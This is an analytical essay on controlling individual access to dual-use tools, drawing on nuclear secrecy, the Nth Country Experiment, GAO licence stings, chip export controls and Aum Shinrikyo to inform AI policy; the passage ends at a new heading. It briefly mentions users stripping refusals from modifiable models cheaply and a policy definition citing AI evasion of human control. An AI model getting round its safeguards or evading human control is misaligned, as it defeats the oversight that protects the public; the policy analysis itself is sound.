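# Governing individual access to dangerous tools: what nuclear, biological and cyber controls suggest for AI

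## What it means to govern individual access to a dual-use tool

Dual-use technologies have both beneficial and harmful uses. A laboratory that makes viruses to test vaccines could make one to start an outbreak, and a program that finds flaws in software is as useful to a thief as to the engineer who repairs them. Most efforts to control such technologies have dealt with states, through treaties and inspections. Individual access, meaning the ability of one person or a small group to obtain and use a tool, is a different problem. Governments, scientists and companies have faced it with nuclear material, pathogens, synthetic DNA, encryption and hacking tools. They now face it with AI models, which can give one person knowledge and skills that used to take training or a team.

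Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI model, compared with what the same person can do using other available resources. So a model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing or from colleagues and find hard to pass on in writing, such as knowing what to change when an experiment fails for no obvious reason. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that experts named tacit knowledge as one reason uplift in biology is so hard to measure.

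### From intent to harm

Someone who wants to cause mass harm has to know what to do, have the skill to do it, get hold of materials and equipment, and deliver the result to its victims. Failure at any step ends the attempt. The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, therefore counts only people who command this "full stack". Sotos notes that designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, yet only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilisation with such weapons.

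The difficulty of each step varies by field. For a nuclear bomb, the main obstacle is getting the fissile material. In biology, much of the difficulty lies in skill, a good part of which is tacit. A hacker's only materials are a computer and a network connection, so nearly all the difficulty lies in knowledge and skill.

A government can try to control information, by classifying a design or asking a journal to withhold a method; materials and tools, by licensing the sale of a substance; or people, by vetting laboratory staff, punishing offenders or watching for plotters. Each of these needs a control point, a stage on the way to harm where someone can check, refuse or record. Examples include the sale of a material and a request to a hosted AI model, which runs on its developer's computers rather than the user's.

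### Counting expected attacks

A simple model shows what these controls are for:

$$\text{expected attacks per year} = N \times p \times s$$

N is the number of people able to carry out an attack, p is the yearly chance that an able person tries, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. "Able" means having the knowledge and skill, so problems with materials, delivery or the police lower s. All the numbers in this table are invented.

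| Invented case | N | p | s | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.002 (one in 500 years) |
| A hundred times as many able people | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.2 (one in 5 years) |
| Larger pool, half as many try | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 20% | 0.1 (one in 10 years) |
| Larger pool, materials harder to get | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% | 0.02 (one in 50 years) |

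The danger grows a hundredfold from the first row to the second because a hundred times as many people have access, and the same small share of them are malicious. The newcomers might well be less skilled, but even if they succeeded only a tenth as often as the original 10,000, expected attacks would rise about elevenfold.

Controls on information mainly limit N, the number of people able to attack. Controls on materials and tools mainly lower s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, though they may also discourage some people from trying. Vetting and deterrence lower p, the chance that a person with access tries in a given year, while police who interrupt a plot lower s. The formula leaves out the burden these measures place on everyone else. If p is one in a million, a rule that applies to all able people burdens 999,999 who will not attack this year for each one who will try.

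Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, gives a fuller model of this kind for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti assumes that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps with planning. The number of capable people then rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. The 1% estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

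AI help also changes who is in the pool. Righetti assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are more likely to attempt an attack than other graduates, which is why a pool eleven times larger raises the risk only sevenfold. Multiplying the central figures for numbers, laboratory skill and yearly attempts, and ignoring operational obstacles, puts these doctorate-holders at about half of the expected skilled attackers without AI help and about a tenth with it. If that is roughly right, background checks in professional laboratories would cover a much smaller share of the risk than they do now.

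Cyberattacks need a slightly different calculation, because one hacker can attack many times a year and the damage varies enormously. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, then compares the result with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applied this method to nine scenarios. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them, and all four factors contributed, with none dominant. In this field, then, AI makes existing attackers more effective as well as adding new ones.

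All such models make the questionable assumption that ability and intent are independent. Sotos points out that a person who acquires the skill in order to use it has a p of 1, whatever the average. Long training probably discourages some of these people, so if AI shortens the training, p among people with the skill could rise along with N.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world in which almost anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, an atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce.

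Bostrom considers the possible responses and finds each inadequate. Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, some of the dismissed physicists will guess the reason. Scientists abroad will discover the method for themselves. No state can remove glass, metal and batteries from its economy. Deterrence fails against what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred from such destruction, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The figure is a guess, but the argument would hold even if it were much smaller.

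The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition" of weak preventive policing, weak global governance and a wide range of human motives. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The danger depends on how much harm each attack does as well as on how easy the technology is to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same five could spend that year making a germ that kills billions, a single success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

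Bostrom thinks that reducing the number of people who want to do such things would help surprisingly little. He estimates that halving this "apocalyptic residual" might cut the risk of devastation by only 5 or 10%. Halving it saves civilisation only if the number of attackers needed for devastation falls between the old number and the new, and nobody knows whether that number is one or in the thousands. This reasoning is sound for civilisation as a whole, but it does not carry over to smaller disasters. In the expected-attacks model, halving the number of attempts halves the number of attacks, which is a large gain for a city or a hospital.

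For a technology like easy nukes, the remaining option is policing good enough to stop nearly every plotter before the act. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, software watches the feed, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom also argues that states might have to build this capacity in advance and keep it on standby, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days and a surveillance system takes years to set up.

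The main objection is that a state able to stop every plotter could also suppress all dissent. Bostrom writes that surveillance on this scale could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never let anyone try a better alternative. Even a system kept on standby makes oppression more likely. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks.

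Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that repression may produce the very people it is meant to catch, which would raise p while the police work on s. The mechanism is believable, though his main illustration is a character in a novel. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts the premise that technology is heading towards easy nukes and warns against relying too much on governance.

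The case for total surveillance also depends on the technology having no other control point, which is true of few real technologies. For biology, Bostrom recommends much milder steps, including background checks in some laboratories and a rule that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers do not own the machines. Hosting an AI model rather than letting anyone download it is a similar choice.

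### How the comparison reached AI policy

In February 2018 twenty-six researchers from universities, companies and civil society groups applied the dual-use idea to AI at length in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). They wrote that AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", and expected it to let more people carry out familiar attacks, more often and against a wider range of targets. One example was the fraudulent message tailored to its victim, which used to take skilled research and might soon not even require the attacker to speak the victim's language. They also warned that automation could give unskilled people abilities that once required expertise. The ideas they wanted researchers to explore included risk assessment before publication, central licensing of access and other lessons from older dual-use fields.

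Five years later, the idea appeared in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its first example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which concerns N, the number of people able to act. The second example, on hacking, doesn't mention lowering barriers for non-experts and concerns the power of the attack. The third was evasion of human control.

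A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. Paul Scharre explained why in a 2023 commentary for the think tank CNAS: training a model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but a user who can modify it may be able to remove its refusals for a few hundred. The NTIA, a US government agency, later applied the same definition to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

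President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Its nearest successor, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, sets up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models". A model qualifies based on its cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The test no longer depends on how much a model helps a novice seeking a biological weapon.

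### Lessons from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI. Hatz ran keyword searches in academic databases and on the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, but excluded those that made no recommendations or barely engaged with a nuclear case. These criteria make the collection useful, but they also favour authors who already thought the comparison worth making.

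The works fall into four problem areas:

- the early development and governance of transformative technologies
- international security risks and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is software with countless uses, that private companies lead its development, and that inspectors cannot find it the way they find uranium. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they matter less than critics suppose, because many authors use the analogy for purposes other than copying nuclear policy. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe a rivalry precisely. Others revive ambitious proposals, such as the 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy, to widen the range of options people will discuss.

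The analogy can also serve as a warning. If a nuclear control worked because fissile material is scarce and detectable, a similar control may not work for AI, which has no such material. This is probably the most valuable use of the analogy for governing individual access, since it requires asking why a control worked before recommending it.

Individuals are a minor topic in the work Hatz categorizes, appearing for instance in a proposal to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors. Two of the four categories are about relations between states, the works on early development are largely about scientists and governments in the 1940s, and those on domestic regulation are about companies and their regulators. Work on other dual-use technologies can also focus on states. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five international security arrangements,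 and the violators in its case studies are all governments: Iran, Russia, Syria and the Soviet Union. Hardly any of this literature covers how a supplier, a laboratory or an AI company should treat one unknown applicant.

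## Nuclear weapon designs and nuclear material

US nuclear law has had rules for individual applicants since the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which limited both what private citizens could say about atomic weapons and what nuclear material they could hold. The secrets have leaked more than once since then, but the material has proved much harder to get, which is probably the main reason no individual or small group has built a nuclear bomb.

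### Secret from the moment it exists

Physicists kept nuclear secrets before any government told them to. In February 1939 Szilard, the physicist in Bostrom's thought experiment, really did begin urging colleagues to withhold their results. *Security Classification of Information*, Quist's history of the American rules, attributes the effort's initial failure mainly to poor communication with the leading French group. By June 1940 a committee was reviewing American papers on fission before publication. Scientists had already held back several, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

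That kind of secrecy depended on a small group of experts who feared the same enemy. After the war, Congress had to write a rule that applied to everyone. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, in December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying strengthened the case for tight control. In April 1946, according to the chronology *Liminal 1946* (2013), a committee added a much harsher secrecy clause.

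The clause created a category called restricted data. It covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) or using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. Anyone who passed on restricted data with reason to believe that someone would use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. If the person intended to injure the country, a jury could recommend the death penalty.

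Quist identifies two features that distinguish restricted data from other official secrets. First, information that fits the definition is restricted from the moment it originates, which is why specialists call it "born classified". No official has to classify it, and the government's only power is to release it. Second, the information does not have to belong to the government. A chemist who thought of a new way to make plutonium would immediately hold restricted data, even without ever having seen a secret document.

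The Department of Energy, which inherited the rule, has applied it less automatically than this suggests. *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), then a section of the department's regulations, allowed only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary to classify information a private person had worked out. They had to do so personally and in writing, and the department had to publish a notice. The Code of Federal Regulations still contains a procedure for classifying such information.

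Some scientists thought from the start that secrecy was futile. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, describes nine young physicists who wrote a manuscript arguing that anyone with the right training could learn what the government kept secret by studying nature. They were soon testing the limits of what they could say. Twenty years later, one of the government's own weapons laboratories tested a version of their argument.

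### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s, American officials worried about the "Nth country", the next state to build a nuclear bomb. In spring 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, began a project to test whether physicists could design one without access to secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government documents, has released much of what is public about the project.

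The laboratory chose two new PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They had studied topics such as liquid helium and the magnetism of atomic nuclei. According to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), none of the three recruits had any training in several of the subjects a weapon designer needs. Their task was to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant" yield, using only unclassified literature.

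Livermore staff, who were also limited to openly published techniques, ran calculations and experiments for the physicists on request and returned the results without comment. To keep tacit knowledge out of the experiment, the physicists and the supervising committee communicated only in writing, since the physicists might have learned from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. W. J. Frank, the weapons designer who introduced the later briefings, thought that transferring understanding was much harder than transferring a few pages of blueprints, and at least as important.

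The group had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and submitted its final report in December 1966. In April 1967 the laboratory gave them the outcome of a hypothetical test. The project took about three person-years, nearly half of which went on the final report and other documentation, so the design took little more than one and a half person-years.

The physicists did have one large advantage over the wartime designers: they knew that a bomb could be built, which no secrecy law could make secret again. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes 1945 testimony by General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, that "the big secret" was that the bomb went off.

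Accounts differ on how well the design would have worked. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told the two remaining physicists it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. A State Department notice from the time called the design workable. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, is unconvinced. Censors removed the conclusions from the laboratory's summary report, but the surviving parts of the technical review are critical. Two Livermore reviewers ran calculations with computer codes that the group had lacked, disagreed with its figures, and thought its confidence in the yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein's hunch is that the device would have yielded a few kilotons at most.

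Documents that the Archive published in 2025 count against part of this scepticism. They show that Frank told officials in the 1968 briefings that the experiment had succeeded, and that this fact was unclassified. The claim of success therefore no longer depends on Dobson's memory of a remark. But the evidence for it is still redacted, so nobody outside the government can check what yield the laboratory calculated.

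The result also applies to fewer people than suggested by the usual summary that three students designed a bomb in a library. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory selected strictly, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had Livermore's computers and support staff. The organisers deliberately left out producing the nuclear material, which they called the first major technical problem, as well as engineering and fabrication.

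Everything the physicists wrote was "born classified", meaning classified from the moment it was created, although it came entirely from open sources. They received security clearances beforehand so that they could lawfully know their own results.

### The Progressive case

Livermore could keep its physicists' design secret because they worked at the laboratory. In 1979 the government tried to keep secret an account of how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance. He had worked it out for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. On 27 February the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of the text was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

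Under the government's unusual theory, officials did not have to show that Morland had obtained a classified document or that anyone had leaked information to him. They only had to show that the article met the definition of restricted data and that the publisher had reason to know the harm it could do (Goodale, 1979, *'Born Classified'*).

The magazine's lawyers answered that the information was already public and that any diligent person could find it. They said that other nations had it or could get it, and that the harm was too speculative and remote to justify blocking publication. Morland and the editor, Erwin Knoll, added that citizens could not judge nuclear policy while the government hid the facts behind it, and that official secrecy gave people a false sense of security.

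The government conceded that some of the material was public but said that a core of it had never been made public. It also argued that scattered public facts can become dangerous once someone selects and combines them. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the wartime bomb, supported the government with a sworn statement that the article's central concepts were not in the public literature.

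On 26 March Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which barred publication until a full trial. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that combining public facts takes skill, since the author has to recognise which facts matter and correctly guess what the sources leave out. He did not think the article would enable a private person to build a hydrogen bomb. He wrote that this requires a large industrial base and teams of scientists, and that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." He worried that a medium-sized country might use the article to avoid approaches that don't work and get its weapon sooner.

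Warren based his decision on the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, but a later court could put that right, whereas wrongly letting it publish might lead to thermonuclear war, which nobody could reverse. This reasoning ignores probability. A government can name an irreversible disaster in almost any dispute about secrets, so a judge also has to ask how much one article changes the odds. Warren's own findings suggest a modest effect, that some countries might move faster. He seems to have felt the difficulty, since before issuing the order he offered both sides a panel of mediators, which the Federation of American Scientists had suggested.

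The injunction lasted less than six months. Knoll told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that while it was in force, a newspaper reporter who had no contact with the magazine spent a week in public libraries in Milwaukee and Waukegan and published an article on thermonuclear weapons. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* (1979). Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, then explained the principles behind the weapons in a letter to another senator.

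On Sunday 16 September, a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed Hansen's letter in full. The Justice Department dropped its case the next day. The magazine's own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, attributes the dismissal to the letter's publication. The appeals court vacated the injunction, and Morland's article appeared in November. In The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*, Knoll put the magazine's legal costs at $150,000 and rising.

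The lawsuit probably helped to spread the information it was meant to contain. A press report from the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, describes government experts as particularly upset by what they believed were leaks from their own secret court filings. Officials who sue over an article also show every reader that it is worth studying. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, raises the question of whether something Morland could work out without a clearance had really been a secret. No higher court ever ruled on whether the government can classify a private citizen's own deductions. A related dispute over published computer code came up in the 1990s.

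### Why leaked designs have not produced a private bomb

Morland's article has been in print since 1979, and no private group has built a hydrogen bomb or any simpler nuclear weapon. Wellerstein points out that a paper design is very little compared with the work of producing the fissile material, shaping the parts and assembling them without being killed. Selden, one of the Livermore physicists, thought after the attacks of September 2001 that a technically very capable terrorist group with a lot of resources could build a nuclear weapon.

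The Livermore project estimated the cost of the material. The National Security Archive reports that, to make five to ten weapons a year, the project's imaginary country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium. These facilities would typically cost $60 million, or about ten times that in today's money. Running them would take several hundred employees and another $10 million a year. Making the plutonium was the largest expense of the whole weapon. A group that wanted only one device could build on a smaller scale, but it would still need a reactor or an enrichment plant, specialised suppliers, and years without being detected.

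Nuclear industry on this scale is hard to hide. Klyman and Piliero observe in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders is relatively easy to notice, and that intelligence agencies watch the small number of places where it happens. States have sometimes hidden such work for years, but they have their own territory, armies and police. A private group would have to do the work in territory that a state controls and polices.

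A thief could avoid all this expense by stealing material that a government has already made. To prevent this, the 1946 Act made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissile material in the country and of every plant able to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The Commission could lend material to researchers and doctors, but never enough for one applicant to build a weapon, and it could take it back from anyone who broke the rules or used it for an undeclared purpose. Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, but holders still needed a licence.

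Operators also have to count what they hold. The basic method is a balance, like a bank's:

$$\text{material unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{measured closing stock}$$

Suppose a store of nuclear material begins the month with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 30. It should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 89.9, somebody has to explain the missing 100 grams. This accounting works best when material comes in sealed, countable items. In a plant that dissolves and reprocesses tonnes of material every year, some always sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error, so accounting alone cannot rule out theft. Operators therefore add guards, cameras and tamper-proof seals.

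Some material still goes missing. About 145 states report to the International Atomic Energy Agency's Incident and Trafficking Database. By the end of 2024 it contained 4,390 incidents since 1993, including 147 from 2024. Of the 4,390, 353 were confirmed or likely cases of trafficking or malicious use, and most of the rest involved things like lost equipment or radioactive scrap metal. A small number of seizures of weapons-usable material involved kilograms, but most involved a few grams. The database includes only cases that governments discovered and chose to report, so it cannot show how much material is in circulation.

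It is hard to measure how much of the good record is due to the difficulty of getting nuclear material, because few groups are known to have tried to build a bomb. If hardly anyone wants one enough to spend years on it, then some of the good record comes from a low p, the chance that an able person tries, and would have happened even if material were easier to get. Still, the difficulty of getting material is the best explanation for why the leaks had so little effect. Each published design adds to N, the number of people who know roughly what to build, but does little to raise s, the chance that they succeed, while none of them can get the plutonium or enriched uranium.

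The physicist Ted Taylor pointed out a limit to this protection in the 1970s. States want reliable weapons with large yields, but a terrorist might be satisfied with an explosion of less than a kiloton in the right place, and so could accept a cruder device. Taylor's argument implies that a group with stolen material would need less skill than the Livermore physicists had, which makes guarding the existing stock more urgent.

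### Radioactive sources, and what undercover buyers could get

Most radioactive material can't be used for a nuclear explosion, and governments have treated it very differently from material that can. Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and builders use them to check welds and measure moisture in soil. The US Congress wanted such by-products of reactors to spread, and in 1946 it told the Commission to distribute them to suitable applicants, with preference for research and medicine. The Commission had to refuse anyone who couldn't handle the material safely. For fissile material, it also had to refuse people who might endanger the nation's defence. Congress set no such condition for by-products, presumably because legislators saw them as a danger to their users' health rather than as a weapon.

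Officials now worry about a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. It would kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon, but it could contaminate part of a city and require an expensive cleanup. The IAEA ranks radioactive sources in five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. A category 3 source can permanently injure someone who handles it for some hours. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or a state acting under an agreement with it, licenses buyers.

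The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has tested this system three times by posing as a buyer. In 2007 its investigators applied for licences in the names of two fake companies. The NRC sent one company a licence within about a month, without visiting it. The investigators altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity and showed it to two suppliers, who agreed to ship industrial gauges that together contained a category 3 amount. The other application went to a state regulator, and the investigators withdrew it when officials said they would visit the company first.

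After this embarrassment, the NRC told its licensing staff to visit or meet applicants they did not know. It also set up national systems to track the most dangerous sources (categories 1 and 2) and check their buyers' licences. These systems did not cover category 3 sources.

In 2016 the GAO reported a second test, using three fake companies. Regulators' checks stopped two of them, but the third got a licence by promising to set up its security arrangements later. Investigators used that licence to get one supplier to commit to selling a category 3 source, then used an altered copy to get the same commitment from another supplier. Together the two sources would have amounted to category 2, but the rules applied to each purchase separately and no one tracked the total.

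In the GAO's third test, reported in 2022, investigators bypassed the regulator by forging licences. They sent copies to two suppliers and paid the invoices. Both suppliers shipped category 3 material, which the investigators refused on delivery so that it was returned safely. The GAO recommended that suppliers confirm every category 3 licence directly with the regulator that issued it, and that licences be made harder to forge. The NRC was already working on new rules for these purchases, but the GAO wanted suppliers to start checking immediately.

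Controls improved after 2007, when visits from officials stopped some false applicants. But suppliers still trusted paper licences provided by customers, and for fifteen years that was enough to defeat the system. The tests show that a licence protects very little unless the seller checks it with the regulator and someone keeps a running total of purchases. They do not show how likely an attack is, because the GAO's investigators had money, time and no fear of prison, and a real plotter would still have had to build a device.

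### Are AI chips the new fissile material?

If nuclear technology is governable because its material can be controlled, people who want to govern AI naturally look for an equivalent, and their candidate is the advanced chip. Developers train leading models on very large numbers of these chips, which few companies can make. Nvidia dominates their design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture. TSMC in turn relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML.

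In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (July 2023), Paul Scharre of CNAS made the case for a system in which governments would track where advanced chips go, license the data centres that train models, and monitor who is training the most capable ones. Countries that joined would get access to powerful models for peaceful purposes, much as the IAEA helps its members with radiotherapy and nuclear power. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, called controlling hardware the best form of governance available, though not the best imaginable. Chips are physical objects that someone has to manufacture and ship, so they are easier to control than data and algorithms, which are almost impossible to keep from spreading. The United States began restricting exports of the most powerful chips to China in October 2022.

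Klyman and Piliero criticize the nuclear analogy but accept that both technologies need a finite physical input. In 2024, the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Klyman and Piliero think governments could limit who can build the most advanced models.

The comparison between chips and fissile material fails once a model has been trained. Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, but a copy of the finished model may run on one server with a handful of chips, and smaller models run on a laptop. Making another copy costs almost nothing. A bomb uses up its plutonium, so the next bomb needs a new supply, and a government that controls plutonium therefore limits the production of every bomb. Controlling chips limits how many organisations can train a model, but it gives a government no similar control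 over how many people can use one.

Scharre conceded the point in the same interview: "All it takes is one person to leak the model". Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful work and military work, such as enriching uranium to bomb grade. They say AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist find a nerve agent. They overstate how clear the nuclear line is, since some research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium, but the contrast is still large.

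*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) made a more sweeping attack. Its argument is based on excludability, meaning how far the holders of a resource can keep others from getting it. Plutonium is highly excludable, but chips are much less so, as reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia processors into China suggest. Chinese companies may also learn in time to make their own. Better algorithms also let developers get the same performance from fewer chips, a problem Heim had raised in 2023. In 2022, the company Together had already trained a model on scattered processors joined by slow connections.

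These objections are weaker when the aim is to control individuals rather than states. Even if a smuggling network supplies chips to a Chinese technology company, one person with a grudge would still need the money, data and engineers for a frontier training run. Chip scarcity therefore keeps individuals dependent on models that others have trained. What they can do with a model depends on whether its developer hosts it, and so can monitor and refuse requests, or releases its weights. A thief or leaker can also release the weights.

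The more serious problem is that the number of chips needed to train a model with a given dangerous ability falls every year, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is set by physics and changes little. A threshold that stops everyone but the largest companies today will therefore stop fewer people later. Chip controls can delay the spread of a particular ability but probably cannot prevent it. Judge Warren made a similar case for secrecy in 1979, when he accepted that other countries might eventually get the hydrogen bomb but still thought it worthwhile to delay them. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can provide such a delay and argues that the real policy question is how to use it.

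Licensing radioactive sources more closely resembles what a company does when it hosts a model. Many people have good reasons to use the product, the supplier can ask who they are, and users can lose access for misuse. The weaknesses the GAO found also apply. A supplier that doesn't check identities may accept a false one, and a customer may split one suspicious request among several suppliers. A developer can close an account faster than the Atomic Energy Commission could recall a source, but it cannot recall a model that someone has already copied.

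## Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax letters

Unlike plutonium, dangerous bacteria live in soil and sick animals, and they reproduce, so scarcity of material cannot explain why private groups have killed so few people with them. Most of the evidence about what does explain it comes from two cases. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent years trying to make biological weapons and, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody with them, though it killed 20 people with nerve gas. In 2001, someone killed five people by mailing anthrax to American journalists and senators. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, these are the only two known attempts by anyone other than a state to make biological weapons and spread them through the air.

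### A cult with money and scientists

Aum began as a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, a nearly blind acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in 1984. He renamed himself Shoko Asahara and predicted an apocalypse. He first taught that his followers would prevent it, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they were supposed to bring it about. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons.

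It also had scientists. Seiichi Endo, who had studied viruses as a graduate student at Kyoto University, ran the biological programme. Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a physician. Much of what outsiders know about their work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the think tank CNAS led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary. His team interviewed and corresponded with several former members, some of them on death row. They left some technical details vague so that the study would not help another group.

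The cult worked with very little interference. In August 1989 the Tokyo government recognised it as a religious corporation, which gave it tax advantages and some legal protection from the state. That November, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. There was an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' home, but the police hardly investigated the group. Three months later Asahara and other members stood for parliament. Asahara got 1,783 votes, became convinced that the public was not worth saving, and told his inner circle to obtain the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison.

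In 1990 cult members sprayed what they believed was the toxin from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill and the authorities noticed nothing. One member had slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning afterwards. In 1993 the cult released anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential district. Neighbours complained about the smell. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The tests showed that the bacteria belonged to a strain used in vaccines.

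The cult's chemical programme was more successful than its biological one. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges critical of the cult. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 for treatment. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) gives a combined death toll of 20 for the two attacks. Danzig explained the difference between the programmes by saying that biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The chemistry was harder than this suggests. Asahara wanted a factory that would make two tonnes of sarin a day. His followers built it in a hurry and shut it down in December 1994 after it leaked, and all the sarin they ever had was made in a laboratory.

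### What went wrong inside Aum

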